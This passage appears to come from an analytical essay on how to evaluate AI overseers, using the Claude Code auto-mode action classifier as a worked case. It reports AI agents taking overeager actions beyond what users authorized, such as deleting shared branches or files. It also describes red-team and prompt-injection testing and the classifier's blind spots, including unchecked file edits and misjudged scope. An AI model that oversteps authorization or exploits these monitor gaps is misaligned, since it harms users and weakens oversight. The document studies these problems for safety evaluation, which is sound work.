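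When there are many slices, the worst one may also look bad only by chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre et al., 2025) shows that this effect grows with the number of groups and suggests averaging accuracy over the three worst groups instead. With 64 groups of images, choosing models by this average led to better worst-group accuracy on five of six datasets than choosing them by the single worst group.

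Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, find that small samples also exaggerate the gap between the best and worst groups, and warn that fixing a gap that isn't real can make a model worse for everyone. They propose measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part due to sampling. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead uses information from related slices, and reports reliable estimates for some groups with fewer than 25 cases. This approach depends on the slices following a common pattern, so it could hide a failure unique to one slice.

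Critics can also say that whoever chooses the slices determines the result. If A's developers combine the 200 severe cases in every 10,000 with 800 routine ones and call the slice "database actions", A's error rate on it is 4.8%, well under the 10% cap. Fixing the slices before the test partly answers this objection. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) adds that evaluations by outsiders may be more credible, although outsiders often have less access to the system and fewer resources. Publishing the verdict and label for each case would let critics define their own slices.

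Finally, making an overseer stricter for the sake of one slice can raise false alarms on every slice. Developers who make A stricter to reduce its severe errors might end up with something like B, which makes three times as many routine errors. The minimum average limits these extra errors, and developers can add a separate cap on false alarms. They can also apply the stricter threshold only to cases that look severe, if the overseer can recognize them.

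The problem is worse if a rule requires equal error rates on all slices. A could meet such a rule by raising its routine error rate from 1% to 20%, which would help nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down". A cap on severe errors doesn't encourage it, because making routine verdicts worse doesn't help an overseer meet the cap.

### Objections to averages

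Averages face some of the same objections. Whoever picks the test cases can change the average. For example, adding 10,000 trivial cases to a 10,000-case test would halve an overseer's measured error rate if it got all the added cases right. Developers can prevent this by drawing the test cases at random from actual use. If the mix of cases later changes, they can recalculate the average using each slice's new share, but they need to know the error rate on each slice.

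A defender of averages can reply that they make better use of limited data. The 1,250 cases that were too few to settle whether the cap on severe errors was met would usually be enough to show that A has the lower average error. Using an average also avoids debate about slices, and it is adequate when no single error can do much harm.

But a more precise average doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. A larger test would make the developers more certain that A makes fewer errors, but it wouldn't show whether 32 severe errors matter more than 196 routine ones.

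The guarantee in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has a similar limit. The method lets an LLM judge abstain when it is uncertain, and ensures with high confidence that the judge's error rate on the cases it does judge stays below a chosen level. The guarantee covers only the average error rate, so the errors could all fall on severe cases.

### What a report should contain

Readers may weigh the consequences of errors differently from the people who ran the test. They can apply their own rule if the report includes the following information.

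Developers should report each slice's share of the test, its expected share in use, and its base rate of bad cases. The base rate matters because the harm from misses depends on how many cases are bad.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends choosing slices, or subgroups, based on the decision at hand before looking at the data, and reporting the worst slice's result next to the average. The report should record who chose the slices and when. Barocas and colleagues also recommend documenting the reasons for such choices. Slices found afterwards belong under a separate heading.

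For every slice, readers need the number of bad cases and misses, and the number of good cases and false alarms. An error rate of 4% could mean one error in 25 cases or 40 in 1,000. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also asks researchers to explain what a confidence interval covers, such as the choice of test cases, repeated runs of the judge, or both.

The report should separate hard cases drawn at random from those that someone wrote or found by searching for failures, and name any model that helped select them, so that readers don't mistake an error rate on selected cases for one in actual use.

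**Label quality.** The labels that decide which cases are severe can also be wrong. A clinician who regraded 20 facts from the benchmark of Fox and colleagues agreed with only three of the models' seven "critical" grades. If only three sevenths of the cases labeled severe in the example were truly severe, and the rest were routine, A's measured error rate on the "severe" slice would be about 9%. With enough test cases, A would then pass the 10% cap despite missing 20% of the truly severe cases.

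Developers should state which changes will trigger a new test, including changes to the overseer, the system it supervises or the mix of cases. The cases within a slice can change too. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 35% when the makeup of the smallest group changed.

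Repeated updates also need a fixed point of comparison. If the rule allows each new version's error rate on severe cases to be one percentage point higher than the last version's, ten updates could add ten points without any of them breaking the rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every version with the same original, or setting a limit on the total decline.

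## The Claude Code action classifier as a worked case

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a real overseer on which these rules could be tried. It approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. In 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers tested it on several sets of dangerous actions, and its miss rate ranged from 5.7% to 81%.

The classifier checks only some of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files without a check because reading changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project folder without one because the user can review those edits in the project's version history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

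In March 2026 the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in two stages. The first stage gives only a yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second stage runs only if the first blocks. It reviews the same material, reasons step by step, and can release the action. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

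### The first figures

Anthropic published these results for the first stage alone and for the whole system.

| Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for example by deleting shared code branches after a vague request to tidy up.

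The figures imply that the second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the flagged overeager ones.

A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The counts are approximate because 6.6% of 52 is 3.4, which is not a whole number of actions. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but that would not narrow the interval much because there would still be only 52 different actions.

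The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set, so if the classifier overlooks the same things people do, its true miss rate is higher than the measured one. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what information to give the classifier, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases. The 10,000 harmless calls came from Anthropic's own staff, whose work may differ from that of its customers.

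### A million actions

Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. By the accuracy identity, the full system is right 0.999 × 0.996 + 0.001 × 0.83 = 99.6% of the time, while approving everything would be right 99.9% of the time. The full system is more accurate only if more than about one action in 200 is dangerous.

| Per million actions | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
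| Both stages | 4,000 | 170 | 99.6% |
| First stage alone | 85,000 | 66 | 91.5% |

Of the three options, those with higher accuracy also have higher miss rates. Compared with approving everything, the full system raises about five false alarms for each dangerous action it stops. Anthropic writes that after a false alarm the agent usually has to retry once, so the full system is the better choice unless the dangerous actions are trivial.

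Using the first stage alone would prevent another 104 misses but cause about 81,000 more false alarms, or roughly 780 for each miss prevented. That is too many to protect a scratch file but might be acceptable to protect a company's database. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be about 7,800 more false alarms for each miss prevented.

If the first stage ran alone, its false alarms would cause retries and also repeatedly return sessions to the user. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, the agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

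### The stress test on ambiguous requests

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests (*Measuring the Permission Gate*). The requests were to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. For each request, the researchers fixed in advance which items the agent could touch and placed similar off-limits items beside them.

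The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode let through 115 of them, or 81% (95% interval 74–87%). The classifier did not check 93 of the 253 actions, including 51 unsafe ones, because auto mode exempts edits to project files. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%). The exemption therefore explains only part of the 81% miss rate. One task, clearing out stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses.

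More than half of the actions in this test were unsafe, which reverses the comparison with approving everything. Auto mode was 46% accurate, slightly above the 44% that approving everything would have scored.

Half of the requests concerned production or shared systems, where a mistake would do more damage. Auto mode missed 75% of unsafe actions in these requests, compared with 88% in the others, and its false alarm rate was 35%, compared with 9%. It seems stricter when the stakes are higher, although the intervals for the two miss rates overlap.

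A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44 of the labels. Wrong labels can't account for much of the 81% miss rate. If 12% of the labels were wrong, and every error had made a safe action look like a miss, the corrected miss rate would still be about 76%.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later outside test, measured harm instead of the classifier's verdicts. With auto mode's rules and a different model as the classifier, 14.8% of 682 tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when nothing checked the agent's actions.

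### The comparison with human testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The classifier then judged the same commands. The published totals are enough to complete the table.

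| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode passed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 11% of the commands and the testers missed 86%. The testers' block rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, lowering the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16. People who approve almost everything are therefore a poor second check.

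The study has no false alarm rate for either side, so an overseer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also does not say how many different commands it used. If the same few dozen recurred, the 1,053 verdicts contain less information than their number suggests. The testers were not protecting their own work, which might have made them less careful than ordinary users.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, but accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

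### The red team and the flagged sessions

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company, an AI safety tester, inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

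The miss rate over both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. But neither company reports how the changes affected false alarms. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

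Another outside evaluation tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times, so the upper confidence bound on the success rate could be as high as 4% if repeated attempts tend to have the same outcome. The test is also weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks switched off.

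Anthropic has also looked for severe harm in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

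These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of dangerous actions, so they are not miss rates. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would fall without any improvement in safety. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so sessions with manual approval may have offered more chances to damage something important.

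### Why the miss rates differ

| Dangerous actions | Number | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks, March | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4%, on separate traffic |
| Red team's attacks, after the changes | Not published | 7% | Not published |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 1,053 | 11% | Not published |
| Real overeager actions, March | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, on separate traffic |
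| Ambiguous requests, April | 142 | 81% | 20% |

These figures are compatible because each describes a different mix of dangerous actions. Suppose the classifier misses 11% of clearly dangerous actions and 70% of ambiguous ones, the rates found in two of the tests. If one dangerous action in ten is ambiguous, it will miss about 17% overall (0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 70%). Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because they tested a different kind of work.

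Anthropic's review of the misses supports this explanation. In most of the cases it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A test of requests with unclear limits will expose this weakness much more often than a test of obvious data leaks.

The classifier also changed between March and August, which may account for some of the difference. Anthropic's August article gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions, and it is not known whether 17% still holds.

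### What each acceptance rule would use

Whether the classifier met a minimum average accuracy would depend almost entirely on its 0.4% false alarm rate. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, raising the miss rate from 17% to 81% would lower accuracy only from 99.58% to 99.52%.

An expected-cost rule needs both error rates, the base rate and the cost of each error. The natural miss rate to use is 17%, because it is the only figure that comes from dangerous actions the agent attempted in real work. Its interval of 8% to 30% means that the expected cost of the misses could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the central estimate.

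Under a worst-slice rule the relevant figure is 81% if ambiguous requests count as a slice, and 17% if they don't. With a 10% cap on the miss rate for each slice, the classifier would pass on synthetic leaks, where the interval is about 4–7%, and fail on ambiguous requests. The result would be undecided for real overeager actions and also for clearly dangerous commands, where the interval is about 9–13%. Someone who worries only about leaks could accept the classifier, while someone who often gives the agent loosely worded instructions should not. (Ji and colleagues made their requests difficult on purpose, so this second person would do better to test ambiguous requests from their own work.)

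The mean loss in the worst cases (CVaR) can't be calculated at all without knowing how much harm each miss would do.

The red team's figures are more useful for comparing two versions of the classifier on the same attacks than for setting an acceptance rule. The study with human testers examines whether auto mode is better than the approval it replaces.

### The missing base rate and severity

Nobody has published the share of real actions that are dangerous. If it is one in 1,000, a miss rate of 17% lets through 170 dangerous actions per million actions. If it is one in 100,000, the same miss rate lets through about two. Even a rough estimate would help. If people carefully labelled 10,000 random actions and found ten dangerous ones, the true share would probably be between 0.05% and 0.18%.

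The number of blocks doesn't show how well the classifier catches dangerous actions. Anthropic cites blocks in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a classifier that stopped nothing dangerous would still block something in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 harmless actions.

The other gap is the lack of miss rates by severity. The roughly nine missed actions could all have been easy to undo, or could have included the worst of the 52. The closest available evidence is the stress test's split between production and other systems, but it covers only four artificial tasks.

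Anthropic could apply its existing severity scale to the 52 overeager actions, but the sample is too small. If ten of them were severe and the classifier had stopped all ten, the upper confidence bound on its miss rate for severe actions would still be 26%. The red team's attacks are a more promising source because Apollo deliberately varied their severity. For real actions, narrowing the confidence interval on the overall miss rate to about 14–20% would take about 600 cases. Anthropic says such cases are scarce because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to record and label it.

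### Anthropic's argument for deployment

In March, Anthropic argued that whether 17% is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Auto mode is a large improvement for users who have switched off all permission checks, since they currently stop nothing, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for users who read every command carefully.

By August, Anthropic had evidence that careful users are uncommon. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. Most prompts are for harmless commands, which partly justifies the high approval rate, but the results with the paid testers suggest that many people approve without reading. That month, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. According to its documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode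 in the terminal and in VS Code, whatever the user's plan.

The evidence supports this argument for inattentive users. In the study, switching from the testers' approval to auto mode cut the miss rate from 86% to 11%. Agents that run longer without interruption will attempt more dangerous actions, but they would have to attempt about eight times as many to cancel the gain. The argument is weaker as a reason for a default, because a default also applies to careful users who never change it. The classifier also may not be good enough for every use, even though it is better than inattentive approval.

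Anthropic itself wrote in March that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice depends on people reading such changes far more closely than the testers read their prompts, since the testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. There is some evidence that they would, because users seem to look harder at some decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But it has not published a miss rate for careful reviewers.
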